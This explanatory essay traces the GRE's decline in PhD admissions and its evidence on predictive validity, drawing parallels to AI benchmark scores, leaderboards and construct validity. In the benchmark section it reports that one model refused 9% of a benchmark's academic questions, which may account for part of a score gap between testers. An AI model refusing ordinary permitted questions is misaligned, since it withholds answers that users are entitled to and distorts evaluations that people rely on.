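# The GRE's decline in PhD admissions and what it suggests for AI benchmarks

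## What are the GRE and an AI benchmark, and what does it mean for a test to predict?

The Graduate Record Examination General Test, or GRE, is a standardized exam for graduate school applicants. It covers verbal reasoning, quantitative reasoning and analytical writing. The nonprofit Educational Testing Service (ETS) owns it. American and Canadian universities began requiring the GRE in the 1950s (Singh Chawla, 2020, *Graduate departments move away from GREs*), but most research programs have since dropped it or made it optional.

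An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers and outside testers use benchmarks to compare AI models. Developers quote the scores when they announce a model, and customers look at them when they choose one.

Did PhD programs move away from the GRE because its scores didn't predict how students do, or for other reasons? Is there better evidence for AI benchmark scores, or could they fall out of use in the same way?

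### The GRE

The exam takes just under two hours. ETS's *GRE Guide to the Use of Scores* (2025) lists 27 verbal questions in 41 minutes, 27 quantitative questions in 47 minutes, and one essay in 30 minutes. Before September 2023, the exam was nearly twice as long. The quantitative questions cover elementary arithmetic, algebra, geometry and data analysis, and test takers have an on-screen calculator. The verbal questions ask test takers to draw conclusions from passages and work out what words and sentences mean. ETS's *Test Content and Structure* describes the essay as an argument about a general issue that requires no specialist knowledge.

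The verbal and quantitative parts each have two sections, and the difficulty of the second depends on the test taker's results on the first. The raw score is the number of right answers, so a wrong answer counts the same as a blank. ETS then converts the raw score to a scale from 130 to 170 by a procedure called equating, which corrects for differences in difficulty, so that a 160 should reflect the same performance whichever questions a person got. The essay is scored from 0 to 6, partly by a computer program.

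The same score can mean different things on the GRE's two main scales. Among the roughly 930,000 people who took the test between July 2021 and June 2024, the average was 151.2 for verbal and 157.6 for quantitative. A score of 160 was higher than 84% of verbal scores but only half of quantitative scores. About 9% of test takers had a perfect quantitative score.

A person's score would also probably change slightly if they took the test again, because of tiredness, lucky guesses or more familiar questions. ETS puts the standard error of a quantitative score at 2.6 points, so someone who scores 153 has a "true" score between 148 and 158, with 95% confidence.

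The fee rose to $249 in August 2026, according to ETS's *Fees for GRE Tests and Related Services*, and each additional score report costs $40. People who can show financial need may apply for a reduction. ETS also sells subject tests in mathematics, physics and psychology. The GRE's owner may change. In January 2026, Yicai Global's *ETS to Sell or Find Investors for GRE, TOEFL* relayed a report that ETS was in talks with several investors, but in August ETS (2026) still presented the GRE as its own in a press release.

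Admissions committees want GRE scores mainly to compare applicants. Applicants come from hundreds of colleges in dozens of countries, where an A can mean very different things, and their letters come from professors the committee may never have heard of. The GRE is the one part of the file that all applicants produce under much the same conditions. ETS has an interest in the test's use when it makes this point, but the point is fair. The score also saves time, since a committee with several hundred files and a few weeks to read them can sort them by score in seconds.

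### A benchmark

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon, the ability people want to know about. Humanity's Last Exam is a simple example. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built it with many outside contributors. They described it first in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) and then in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (*Nature*, 2026).

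The phenomenon here is academic knowledge and reasoning at the level of a human expert. The task is to answer 2,500 questions in mathematics, the natural sciences, the humanities and other subjects. Specialists wrote the questions, and each has a single clear answer that a quick internet search will not turn up. Some are multiple-choice and the rest need a short answer, so a computer can grade them. The metric is the percentage of right answers. A model gets no credit for replying "I don't know", as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out, so guessing can only raise its score, as it can for a student taking the GRE.

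Every reported score was below 30% in September 2025, according to the same paper. Anthropic has since published a score of 60.9% for its model Claude Fable 5.1, or 65.0% with tools, in a table that the software company Vellum reproduced.

These figures need some care because testing conditions vary more for benchmarks than for exams. Anthropic reported a score of 57.8% without tools for the earlier Claude Fable 5, while the independent tester Artificial Analysis got 53%. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model refused to answer 9% of the questions. The refusals may explain some of the gap, but the two testers could also have differed in other ways.

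### What the scores stand for

GRE and AI benchmark scores are useful when they predict results that would take longer to measure directly. A PhD program wants students who will finish and do good research, but it may wait five years or more to learn whether it picked them. A company that wants a model to answer its customers' letters can test the model on real letters and have staff check the replies, but that could take weeks for each model.

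A test gives a rough answer quickly and cheaply. Benchmarks are especially convenient because they run without direct human involvement, and *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) describes how developers may run them repeatedly while building a model to check its progress. GRE and benchmark scores are both proxies, cheap measurements that stand in for an outcome that is slow or expensive to observe.

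A test's *criterion* is the outcome it is meant to predict. For the GRE, this could be first-year grades, finishing the degree, time to finish, or number of papers published, and a score might predict one of these and be useless for another. ETS accepts that the GRE would not be the best guide to how long students take to graduate or how often they publish. So a study that finds no link between GRE scores and publications does not contradict one that finds a link with grades.

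*Predictive validity* is how well a score forecasts the criterion. *Construct validity* is how well the test measures the ability it is said to measure. A test can have one without the other. Among schoolchildren, shoe size predicts reading skill fairly well because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons, but it doesn't measure reading. Conversely, an excellent geometry test might not help predict who will finish a PhD in history.

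Construct validity is a concern for benchmarks because a narrow task often carries a broad label. Bean and colleagues cite GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems meant to measure "multi-step mathematical reasoning". They also mention benchmarks that reuse questions from the AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model could do well on these questions and still go wrong with larger numbers. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks and found that 53.4% offered some evidence of construct validity.

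In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji and colleagues argued that no dataset can measure general capability, because no dataset can contain everything. This seems right as an objection to labeling a benchmark a test of general capability, but a particular benchmark might still predict a particular criterion. We can check this only by collecting data on both.

### From a correlation to variance explained

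Researchers usually express predictive validity as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. At 1, the outcome rises by the same amount with each additional point of score. At 0, fitting a straight line to the data doesn't help predict one from the other. The square of the correlation is the *variance explained*, and a small example shows where it comes from.

Suppose five students take a test scored from 1 to 5, and some years later their professors rate their work, also from 1 to 5.

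| Student | Test score | Later rating | Rating predicted from score | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2.4 | 0.16 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 2.7 | 1.69 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 3.0 | 4.00 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 3.3 | 2.89 |
| E | 5 | 3 | 3.6 | 0.36 |

The average rating is 3. Without the scores, the best guess is 3 for everybody, and the squared errors of those guesses add up to 10. The correlation between score and rating is 0.3. In this example, the best straight-line prediction is 3 plus 0.3 for every point a student's score is above the average. The squared errors now add up to 9.1. Using the scores has reduced the total by 9%, which is 0.3 squared. By the same rule, a correlation of 0.2 explains 4% of the variance and one of 0.5 explains 25%.

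A score that explains 9 percent of the variation in later performance is not much use for predicting how one student will do, but it can help a committee choose among many applicants. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 places, and their scores and later performance both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.3. A lottery would admit about 10 of the 100 applicants who would go on to do best. Taking the 100 highest scorers would admit about 22 of them.

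Choosing by score more than doubles the yield and takes the committee almost no effort, but it also turns away 78 of the best 100 applicants. If the committee compared two applicants picked at random, the one with the higher score would turn out better about 60% of the time, modestly above the 50% expected from a coin flip.

In *GRE Test Validity*, ETS researchers Bridgeman and Kell make a related case for small correlations by comparing the GRE's correlations with graduate grades to familiar ones from medicine and everyday life. The GRE writing score, for example, has a correlation of 0.27 with grades in biological and biomedical doctoral programs. The correlation between ever having smoked and getting lung cancer within 25 years is only 0.08, and between height and weight among American adults it is 0.44.

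The smoking comparison makes the GRE look somewhat better than it should. Most smokers never get lung cancer, and a correlation with a rare outcome stays low even when the cause multiplies the risk many times over. Graduate grades are not a rare outcome, so this explanation doesn't apply to the GRE. Still, the comparison shows that you can't judge how useful a predictor is from its correlation alone.

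Their other, better argument is that a test may be poor at ranking people in the middle and still identify a group in which more people struggle. In data from six master's programs in biology and biomedical science, quantitative scores explained less than 4% of the variance in first-year grades. But when Bridgeman and Kell compared the top and bottom quarters of scorers within each department, they found the scores very useful for identifying students at risk of an average below B−.

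### Three uses of a score

How much accuracy a test needs depends on what people do with the result.

Ranking candidates by score works tolerably well when their scores are far apart and badly when they are close. ETS estimates that two GRE quantitative scores must differ by about 7.4 points before one can be 95% confident that the difference is meaningful. Scores of 160 and 165 are closer than that, even though a 160 is higher than the scores of 50% of test takers and a 165 is higher than those of 67%.

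Leaderboards of AI models have the same difficulty. On Humanity's Last Exam with tools, the three Anthropic models in the table that Vellum reproduced scored 65.0%, 63.8% and 63.6%. If the 2,500 questions are a sample from a larger pool of possible questions, each score has a standard error of about one point, so the order of the three could easily be due to chance. All three were tested on the same questions, which makes the comparison a little more reliable than those standard errors suggest. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results.

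A test can also be used as a cut-off, which excludes everyone who scores below it, whatever else is in their file. Errors in the score then matter only for people near the line, but for them an error can decide the outcome. ETS advises against using a minimum GRE score as the sole ground for rejection. Departments have often used one anyway, and the American Physical Society describes physics professors who had a lower limit in mind even where their department advertised none. One of them told the education researcher Julie Posselt that there was no fixed cut-off, but the quantitative score should be around the 90th percentile or higher. On the 2021–24 figures, a 169 is at the 86th percentile, so only a perfect score would now meet that informal minimum. For AI models, the nearest equivalent is a release gate, a test whose result affects whether, or under what safeguards, a developer releases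 a model.

Finally, the committee may read the score together with grades, letters and a personal statement, as ETS recommends. The score's value then depends on how much it adds to the rest of the file, rather than on its correlation with the criterion alone. Suppose that GRE scores and college grades each have a correlation of 0.3 with later performance. If the two are uncorrelated with each other, together they explain 18% of the variance, half of it from the GRE. If they have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, together they explain 12%, and the GRE adds only 3 percentage points to what grades explain alone. Similarly, when a company has already tried a model on its own work, the value of the model's benchmark score depends on how much it adds to the results of that trial.

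## How did the GRE stop being a standard PhD requirement?

Most of the change happened between 2016 and 2022. Departments mostly decided for themselves, and some dropped the requirement years before others.

### How the requirement spread

Harvard, Yale, Princeton and Columbia tested the earliest versions of the GRE on their students in 1936, and the standardized test dates from 1949 (Ledford et al., Eos, 2020). Graduate schools widely adopted it in the 1950s. Suzanne Ortega, president of the Council of Graduate Schools, told Quartz that the test "had inclusion as a goal". Many veterans were applying to graduate school with government support, and a good score let them show they were ready even if they hadn't attended a selective private university.

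By the early 2010s, nearly all PhD programs in some fields required the GRE. Miller (2013), in *Admissions Criteria and Diversity in Graduate School*, found that 96% of the roughly 180 physics programs in a national directory required it.

Miller, a physicist who wanted departments to rely less on the GRE, thought that rankings helped keep it in place. At the time, a program's average GRE score made up 12% of the *US News* ranking formula, while the student–faculty ratio and the share of faculty with awards together made up 7%. A department that admitted applicants with low scores could therefore expect a lower ranking, however well those students did later.

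### How committees used the scores

About a quarter of the physics programs that required the GRE published a minimum score for the quantitative section, according to Miller. The median minimum was 700 out of 800 on the old scale. The standard error was around 60 points, so a committee couldn't reliably tell a 740 from an 800.

Many departments also had a minimum score for the Physics GRE, a separate subject test. *Investigating approaches to diversity in a national survey* (Potvin, Chari and Hodapp, 2017) reports that 32% of physics doctoral programs said they filtered applicants this way. The true share was probably higher. *Investigating institutional influence on graduate program admissions* (Mikkelsen, Young and Caballero, 2020) notes that several programs that denied filtering also reported a "rough cut-off" or a preferred score.

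A department's decisions can follow a rough cut-off even when nobody has written it down. *Using machine learning to understand physics graduate school admissions* (2019) examined one physics program's decisions on domestic applicants and found no strict minimum, but numerical measures mattered most, including the Physics GRE score, college grades and the GRE quantitative score. Mikkelsen and colleagues report that a model using only college grades and the Physics GRE score could predict admission with 75% accuracy. That is less impressive if the program rejected most applicants, since a model that predicted rejection for everyone would also have been right most of the time.

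Miller also noted that a committee can have much the same effect without a cut-off. If it sorts a spreadsheet by GRE score and reads from the top, the applicants at the bottom may never get a proper reading.

For *Physics GRE Scores of Prize Postdoctoral Fellows in Astronomy* (2015), Levesque, Bezanson and Tremblay asked people who had won prestigious astronomy fellowships between 2010 and 2015 for their Physics GRE scores. A cut-off at the 60th percentile would have excluded 44% of the US fellows. This is a good argument against a strict minimum, but it doesn't show that the score was uninformative. The same cut-off would exclude about 60% of all test takers, so the fellows had done somewhat better than test takers in general. Some of that difference may be because admissions committees had already selected on the score.

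Some departments relied less on the test. When Brown University changed its policy in 2019, its graduate dean, Andrew Campbell, told The Brown Daily Herald that the programs dropping the requirement had been giving scores less weight for some time (*PhD programs eliminate GRE requirement*, 2019). For those programs, the new policy did more to spare applicants the test fee than to change how committees chose among them.

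### The first departures

The National Science Foundation, a funder, was the first large institution to stop asking for GRE scores. Its Graduate Research Fellowship Program dropped them in 2010, and the National Institutes of Health stopped requiring them for its training grants and individual fellowships in 2015, according to ASBMB's *GRExit or retain*. Neither change affected demand for the test much at first, because fellowship applicants usually still needed a score to get into a program. The number of test takers grew by 7% in 2013–14, ETS said in a press release carried by PR Newswire (2014), and peaked at 584,677 in 2016, according to BestColleges.

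In astronomy and physics, professional societies called for less reliance on the GRE before most departments changed their requirements. Levesque and colleagues noted that nearly all US astronomy programs still required the Physics GRE in 2015. The American Astronomical Society then issued a statement on limiting the use of GRE scores in admissions. *The Physics GRE does not help applicants "stand out"* (2020) cites it with the date 2018. By 2019 the American Association of Physics Teachers had also recommended against using the Physics GRE. Yet Singh Chawla reports that physics departments were among the slowest to drop the GRE when the journal *Science* looked at leading universities that year.

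Life sciences programs were the first to drop the GRE requirement. They began as early as 2016, according to The Harvard Crimson, and people soon called the movement "GRExit". The University of Michigan's Program in Biomedical Sciences stopped requiring scores for the 2018–2019 admissions cycle, The Gazelle reported. Joshua Hall of the University of North Carolina eventually counted nearly 300 biomedical and biological sciences programs that had dropped the test, according to the Arizona Daily Star.

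In the fall of 2019, the movement spread to other fields. Princeton dropped the requirement in 14 programs, including classics and molecular biology. Brown let its 51 doctoral programs decide, and 24 dropped the requirement, including American studies, chemistry and computer science (*Brown eliminates GRE test requirement for 24 doctoral programs*, 2019). In the geosciences, the number of programs that had dropped the GRE or made it optional rose from zero in May to 30 in December, according to Ledford and colleagues.

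All of this was before anyone had closed a test center because of Covid-19.

### The pandemic, and the *Science* surveys

In March 2020 the University of Alabama announced that 95% of its departments had waived their admissions tests for 2020 and 2021. Astronomy or physics departments at Harvard, Cornell and Caltech also temporarily waived the GRE. By July, about half of US physics and astronomy departments no longer required the GRE or the Physics GRE, according to estimates reported by Singh Chawla.

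Many of the temporary waivers became permanent. At the University of California, Berkeley, most departments dropped the test during the first year of the pandemic because applicants had trouble taking it. A year later most applicants could take it again, but only 13 of more than 125 graduate programs chose to require it, Inside Higher Ed reported.

Michigan's graduate school went further than making the GRE optional. It announced in *Discontinuing the Use of the GRE in Rackham Ph.D. Admissions Decisions* that PhD programs would stop using the test from the 2022–2023 admissions cycle. Under an optional policy, applicants with high scores can still send them, and those scores can still sway committees.

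*Science* looked at the application requirements of PhD programs in eight science-related disciplines at 50 top-ranked US universities. In 2018, 84% of these programs required the GRE. In 2022, 3% did, as Quartz reported.

In 2018, GRE requirements differed widely between fields. In molecular biology, 44% of programs had already stopped requiring the test, as had about a third in neuroscience and ecology. Harrell reported in the University of Pittsburgh's staff newspaper that *Science* expected the molecular biology figure to reach 50% within one application season. The average share of programs requiring the test across all eight fields was still 84%, so nearly every program in the other five must have required it.

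These surveys are good evidence about leading science departments, but they leave out the humanities, professional programs, master's degrees and every university outside the top 50. They also group programs that welcome scores without requiring them with programs that refuse to look at them, so the 3% figure doesn't mean that 97% of committees had stopped reading scores. One survey was done before the pandemic and the other after its first two years, so they can't show how much of the fall would have happened without the pandemic.

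Some programs not covered by the surveys still require the GRE. A form for biology applicants at Florida State University lets them apply for a waiver if they can show, for example, at least four months of relevant research or a co-authored paper. Under such a policy, applicants are still expected to send a score by default, but they can offer other evidence instead.

### Fewer tests, and an owner under strain

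The number of people taking the GRE fell to 541,750 in 2017 (Byrne, 2024, *GRE Woes Lead To Fifth ETS Downsizing In Five Years*) and then kept falling. *A Snapshot of the Individuals Who Took the GRE General Test* (ETS) gives exact numbers for five July-to-June testing years.

| Testing year | All test takers | US citizens | Non-US citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | 467,277 | 250,274 | 216,936 |
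| 2020–21 | 366,686 | 180,294 | 186,357 |
| 2021–22 | 341,574 | 124,151 | 217,392 |
| 2022–23 | 319,101 | 97,676 | 221,404 |
| 2023–24 | 256,215 | 85,877 | 170,315 |

In 2024–25 the total was below 200,000 (Byrne, 2026, *ETS Mulls Selling Its Crown Jewels*), about a third of the peak.

Until 2022–23, the entire decline in the table was among US citizens. Slightly more foreigners took the test that year than in 2019–20. Their numbers then fell by 23% in a single year, but changes in PhD admissions may not be the main reason. Fewer foreigners may have been planning to study in the United States.

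The decline also varied widely by the field test takers said they hoped to study. Between 2019–20 and 2023–24, the number choosing the humanities and arts fell by 81%, and the number choosing education fell by 84%. The drop was 58% for the life sciences, 52% for engineering, 36% for the physical sciences and only 10% for business. Some of this is due to people leaving the question blank or being undecided, but their share rose only from 18% to 24%, far too little to explain a fall of four-fifths. So the humanities, which the *Science* surveys leave out, seem to have moved away from the test at least as decisively as the sciences.

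These figures are a poor measure of PhD admissions in particular. Only 17% of test takers in 2023–24 said they wanted a doctorate, while 29% said they wanted a master's degree and 47% didn't answer. A fall in test taking could therefore come from master's programs as easily as from PhD programs.

The GRE's decline has hurt ETS, though it isn't the organization's only problem. Its revenue was $1.1 billion in 2024, about half its 2018 level, and more than 700 of its workers lost their jobs at the end of 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Admissions testing giants agree merger*. ETS had also lost its contract to run the SAT and other tests for the College Board, which was worth about $300 million a year, according to Yicai Global. Its English test, the TOEFL, faced cheaper rivals.

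In January 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported talks to sell the GRE and the TOEFL together for about $500 million. The potential buyers reportedly included the investment firms Hillhouse, Nexus and Veritas.

In June, ETS instead agreed to buy ACT, the company behind the ACT college admissions test, from Nexus, according to Higher Ed Dive. In November, it sold Kira Talent, a platform for video interviews and written assessments, to the Canadian company Passage (Martin, 2026, *Passage acquires Kira Talent from ETS in AI admissions push*).

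### Weighing the causes

People usually cite some mix of four reasons for the GRE's decline: test centers closed, studies found that scores predicted little, the test kept some groups out, and programs wanted more applicants. The dates help somewhat to distinguish these reasons.

Test center closures explain why so many programs stopped requiring scores in the spring of 2020, but not why life sciences programs had started doing so four years earlier, or why most programs never went back. ETS launched an at-home version of the test in April 2020. Some applicants still had trouble taking it because they had no quiet room or shared a computer with their family, but access clearly improved over the next year.

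The table above supports this. The number of foreign test takers fell by 14% in 2020–21 and fully recovered the following year, while the number of US citizens fell by 28% and then by another 31%. If closed test centers had been the main obstacle, the number of Americans should have recovered too. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups may apply to different kinds of programs, and foreign applicants whose grades are hard to interpret have more reason to send an optional score. Suspending a test requirement didn't have to lead to dropping it permanently. Colleges also suspended SAT requirements during the pandemic, and all eight Ivy League universities have since announced a return to admissions tests.

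I think the closures mostly mattered by giving every department a free trial.

Departments that would never have voted to drop the GRE requirement in 2019 had to admit a class without it in 2020. They could then do so again without first agreeing that dropping it was a good idea.

In biomedicine, the validity studies fit the order of events fairly well. One of the studies campaigners cite most, from 2017, followed biomedical students, and biomedical programs were among the first to drop the GRE. There is also direct evidence that research changed minds. Ledford and colleagues describe how Kim Cobb, a professor in Georgia Tech's School of Earth and Atmospheric Sciences, gave her colleagues a presentation on the test before the school voted to drop it.

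But some programs dropped the requirement before 2017, and the National Science Foundation had stopped asking for scores in 2010. Humanities programs dropped it in 2019, when the available studies were mostly about scientists. ETS told Georgia Tech that the GRE measures readiness for graduate work, and didn't claim that it predicts who will finish. A study showing no link between scores and completion therefore contradicted what many professors believed about the test more than what ETS said about it.

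Concern about access is old, which makes it harder to date. Miller's 2013 article cites a 1996 piece that called standardized tests poor indicators of ability in physics and criticized the gap between men's and women's scores. If both complaints were familiar for twenty years before departments acted on them, neither alone can explain the timing. People had also long complained about the cost of the test, which in 2020 was $205 plus $27 for each score report.

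The dates also don't show whether departments dropped the GRE out of concern about access or doubts about prediction, because the same people usually had both. Princeton University (2019) reported that many professors in the departments dropping the GRE thought it wasn't the best predictor of success. A month later, Spike's *Rethinking the GRE* (2019), in the university's alumni magazine, described the same decision as a step to encourage diversity, and both accounts are probably right.

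In the late 2010s, dropping the GRE requirement became visible and respectable. Campaigners kept public lists of programs that didn't require the test, and applicants could consult them before deciding where to apply. The lists included well-known universities, which made it harder to see not requiring the GRE as a sign of low standards.

Departments also compete for applicants. In the first year after Boise State's geoscience department dropped the GRE, its doctoral programs received more than twice as many applications as in any earlier year. That figure covers one department and comes from people who wanted the test gone, but a neighboring department that heard about it would have had a reason to drop the test too, whatever it thought of the research. Each department that did so also made the GRE a worse deal for applicants, who paid the same fee for a score that fewer programs asked for.

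Competition for applicants would produce the observed pattern of slow change at first, and then whole fields dropping the requirement within a year or two. So would professors reading the same studies and persuading one another, and departments rarely announce that they changed a policy to get more applications. The clearest recent case of competition is at a university far from the top 50. In October 2026, South Carolina's historically Black public university, SC State, waived its graduate application fee and its GRE requirement for spring 2027 in the same announcement (SC State, 2026), which looks like recruitment rather than a judgment on the test.

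## Do GRE scores predict how PhD students do?

GRE scores predict graduate grades only modestly. They predict who finishes a PhD weakly in some sciences and not at all in others, and there is little evidence that they predict who publishes. The test's supporters and critics have found more similar numbers than their papers' titles suggest.

### Observed and corrected correlations

The case for the test rests mainly on *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Predictive Validity of the Graduate Record Examinations* (2001), which combines the results of earlier studies. Kuncel, Hezlett and Ones pooled 1,753 samples with 82,659 graduate students in total. They measured how strongly eight outcomes correlated with GRE scores and, where they had the data, with college grades.

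They give each GRE correlation in two forms. The observed correlation is the average among students who enrolled. The corrected correlation is a higher estimate that adjusts for two things that weaken the observed one. First, enrolled students have a narrower range of scores than applicants do. Second, outcomes are noisy. Two professors may disagree about the same student, and no test can predict which of them will do the rating.

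| Outcome | Students (approx.) | Verbal: observed | Verbal: corrected | Quantitative: observed | Quantitative: corrected | College grades: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year grades | 46,000 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Overall graduate grades | 14,000 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Faculty ratings | 5,000 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Comprehensive exam scores | 1,200 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
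| Finishing the degree | 6,300 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Publications and conference papers | 3,300 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.11 | no data |
| Citations | 2,300 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.23 | no data |

A quantitative score explains 6% of the variance in first-year grades if we use the observed correlation, but 14% if we use the corrected one.

Some correction is reasonable, because a committee wants to know how well scores predict performance among applicants. But the correction for faculty ratings is hard to justify. Kuncel and colleagues based it on research about workplace supervisors, whose ratings are quite unreliable, rather than on data about how consistently professors rate graduate students. This correction alone raises the correlation for quantitative scores from 0.25 to about 0.35. If professors who have worked with a student for years agree with one another more than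 supervisors do, the correction is too large.

The corrections also favor the GRE in the comparison with college grades. Kuncel and colleagues adjusted the GRE correlations for the narrow range of scores, but made no such adjustment for college grades. College grades predict first-year graduate grades somewhat better than either GRE score does before correction, but the GRE scores predict them slightly better after it. It would be safer to say that GRE scores and college grades predict first-year graduate grades about equally well.

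GRE scores and college grades also predict better together than separately. For a combined measure of graduate grades and faculty ratings, Kuncel and colleagues estimate a corrected correlation of 0.46 for verbal and quantitative scores together, and 0.53 with college grades added. By the same formula, college grades alone would have a correlation of about 0.35. So adding GRE scores to a transcript seems to improve predictions a fair amount, although the problems with the corrections affect these figures too.

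The 2001 analysis mixed master's and doctoral students. Kuncel and other co-authors separated them in *The validity of the graduate record examination for master's and doctoral programs* (2010), which covered nearly 100 studies and 10,000 students. GRE scores predicted first-year grades, overall grades and faculty ratings about equally well for both groups. The figures in the table are therefore probably a decent guide to PhD students for those three outcomes.

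### Grades

*The Limitations of the GRE in Predicting Success in Biomedical Graduate School* (Moneta-Koehler, Brown and colleagues, 2017), one of the papers that critics of the GRE cite most, agrees with Kuncel and colleagues about grades. It followed 683 students who entered Vanderbilt University's biomedical PhD program between 2003 and 2011, 495 of whom had complete admissions data. The students all took the same intensive course in their first semester, so their grades are easier to compare than grades from different courses.

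The researchers expressed effects in standard deviations, which measure how spread out a set of numbers is. In this group, one standard deviation was 67 points on the GRE's old scale of 200 to 800. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on the quantitative section had first-semester grades 0.29 standard deviations higher, slightly more than the observed correlation in the meta-analysis.

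Part of the GRE's predictive power overlaps with what a committee could learn from the rest of the application. After the researchers controlled for the other GRE scores, college grades, college selectivity and several personal characteristics, the quantitative and verbal scores each had an effect of 0.16, compared with 0.28 for college grades.

The GRE was worse at predicting overall grades, which at Vanderbilt covered the first two years of courses. The verbal score still had a small effect, 0.11, but the quantitative score no longer had an effect distinguishable from zero. The effect of college grades hardly changed.

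This is a limited success for a PhD program. Vanderbilt students spent an average of 5.7 years in their programs, two on courses and the rest on research. Even Bridgeman and Cline of ETS accept, in *Can the GRE predict valued outcomes?* (2022), that "mere grade prediction is of limited value" and that professors would rather know who will finish and who will be good at research.

### Faculty ratings and exams

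Ratings by professors are closer to what departments care about, and in the meta-analysis GRE scores predict ratings and grades about equally well. In the Vanderbilt data, how well the scores predict ratings seems to depend on what professors are rating.

After each thesis defense, Vanderbilt asked the student's mentor to rate the new graduate on ten qualities. Moneta-Koehler and colleagues had these ratings for 210 people. Students with higher GRE verbal scores were rated better at handling coursework, keeping up with the literature and writing. The effect was 0.29 standard deviations for coursework and 0.17 for each of the other two. GRE writing scores predicted the rating for leadership, but with so many comparisons, this may be due to chance. Quantitative scores predicted none of the ten ratings, and no GRE score predicted the mentor's overall assessment of the graduate as a productive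 scientist.

Only graduates were rated, so the analysis excludes students who did badly enough to leave, and the GRE might still identify some of them. But if the score were a good guide to research ability, it should have correlated at least somewhat with graduates' creativity in designing experiments or with their output, and it didn't.

The results for exams are similar. Many programs require PhD students to pass a major exam before they concentrate on a dissertation. The verbal score's observed correlation with scores on these exams is 0.34, the highest for the GRE in the table, but it comes from only 11 samples. Essentially all of them are in the social sciences, where the exam often tests how well students know the field. At Vanderbilt, no GRE score predicted who passed the qualifying exam. However, 88% of the students had passed, which left little variation to predict, and Moneta-Koehler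 and colleagues say their exam tests critical thinking and experimental design more than coursework.

The subject tests predicted nearly every outcome in the meta-analysis, including exam results, better than the General Test did. Their observed correlation with finishing the degree was 0.32, more than twice that of the verbal or quantitative score. Kuncel and colleagues suggest that people who know a lot about a subject may also be more interested in it, and so more likely to persist.

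### Finishing the degree

People arguing about the GRE bring up whether students finish their PhDs more than any other outcome, but this is hard to predict from any test of reasoning. Bridgeman and Cline cite a federal survey of people who had left graduate school. The eight most common reasons for leaving included a change in family status, conflict with a job, money and dissatisfaction with the program, but not lack of ability.

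The observed correlation of 0.14 in the meta-analysis is small but could still be useful. If 60% of students finish overall, this correlation would mean that about 67% of those scoring one standard deviation above the average finish, compared with 53% of those scoring one standard deviation below.

However, the results differ widely between fields. In mathematics and the physical sciences, the quantitative score had an observed correlation of 0.22 with completion, about the same as its correlation with grades. In the life sciences, its correlation with completion was −0.07, so students with higher scores were very slightly less likely to finish. Each figure comes from fewer than 2,000 students. Later studies mostly fit this pattern.

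**Biomedical programs.** At Vanderbilt, GRE scores didn't predict who finished. Moneta-Koehler and colleagues estimate that a quantitative score one standard deviation higher changed the probability of graduating by −1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from −5 to +3. A large benefit is therefore unlikely among students like these. The main weakness is that the analysis counted the 17% of students who were still enrolled as not having graduated, but it compared students within the same entering year, which should remove much of the problem.

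Vanderbilt's students averaged roughly 100 points above the national mean on each section, so these results are weak evidence about applicants with low scores. A separate program at the same university provides better evidence on such applicants. Sealy, Saunders and colleagues (2019), in *The GRE over the entire range of scores lacks predictive ability*, studied students from underrepresented groups who entered that program between 2007 and 2011. The admissions committee received their GRE scores but essentially ignored them, and relied on letters, personal statements and interviews. The students' scores ranged from the 1st to the 91st percentile.

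This design is rare and valuable, but it included only 32 students. Two left early because of health problems, two left with a master's degree, and 28 earned a PhD. The researchers analyzed only those 28, so they couldn't test whether scores predicted completion. Even if they had included the other four, they could have learned little about completion from so few departures.

The program does provide good evidence that a committee that reads applications carefully and interviews everyone can find people with very low scores who go on to earn PhDs. Five of the 28 graduates had scored no higher than the 30th percentile on either section, and one of them received the best faculty evaluation in the group. The program also provided a supportive community and chose its mentors for their skill, so other departments might not get the same results just by ignoring scores.

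**Physics and chemistry.** The largest study of this question in physics is *Typical physics Ph.D. admissions criteria limit access to underrepresented groups* (Miller, Zwickl and colleagues, 2019). Miller, who led the study, had called for less reliance on the GRE in a 2013 article. His team collected records for 3,962 students who entered 24 physics PhD programs between 2000 and 2010, about 13% of everyone who started a physics PhD in the United States in those years. They estimated how completion varied with college grades and GRE scores, accounting for sex, race, citizenship and program rank.

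The quantitative score did predict completion, although the paper's full title ends with "fail to predict doctoral completion". The link was statistically significant among all students and among US students, meaning that an estimate this far from zero would turn up less than 5% of the time if there were no real link. Among US students, men with quantitative scores at the 90th percentile of physics test takers were 9 percentage points more likely to finish than men at the 10th, and for women the difference was 12 points. A college GPA of 4.0 rather than 3.0 went with an increase of 12 points for men and 14 for women. Neither the verbal score nor the Physics GRE score was significantly linked to completion.

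The researchers also note that the quantitative score wasn't a statistically significant predictor when they analyzed US men and US women separately. This is mostly because each group had fewer students. The estimated effect was about the same for men as for all US students. It was larger for women, but very uncertain because there were only 402 of them.

A follow-up, *Analyzing admissions metrics as predictors of graduate GPA* (2021), shows how arbitrary the significance threshold can be. It used a different method and left out program rank. The estimated effects were similar, but the p-value for the quantitative score (the probability of a result at least that extreme if there were no link) rose from 0.04 to 0.07. That moved it past the usual threshold of 0.05, so the score was no longer significant. In *Do GRE scores help predict getting a physics Ph.D.?* (2019), Weissman combined the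 quantitative and Physics GRE scores from the original study and found an effect about 4.5 times its standard error, when about twice is usually enough for significance.

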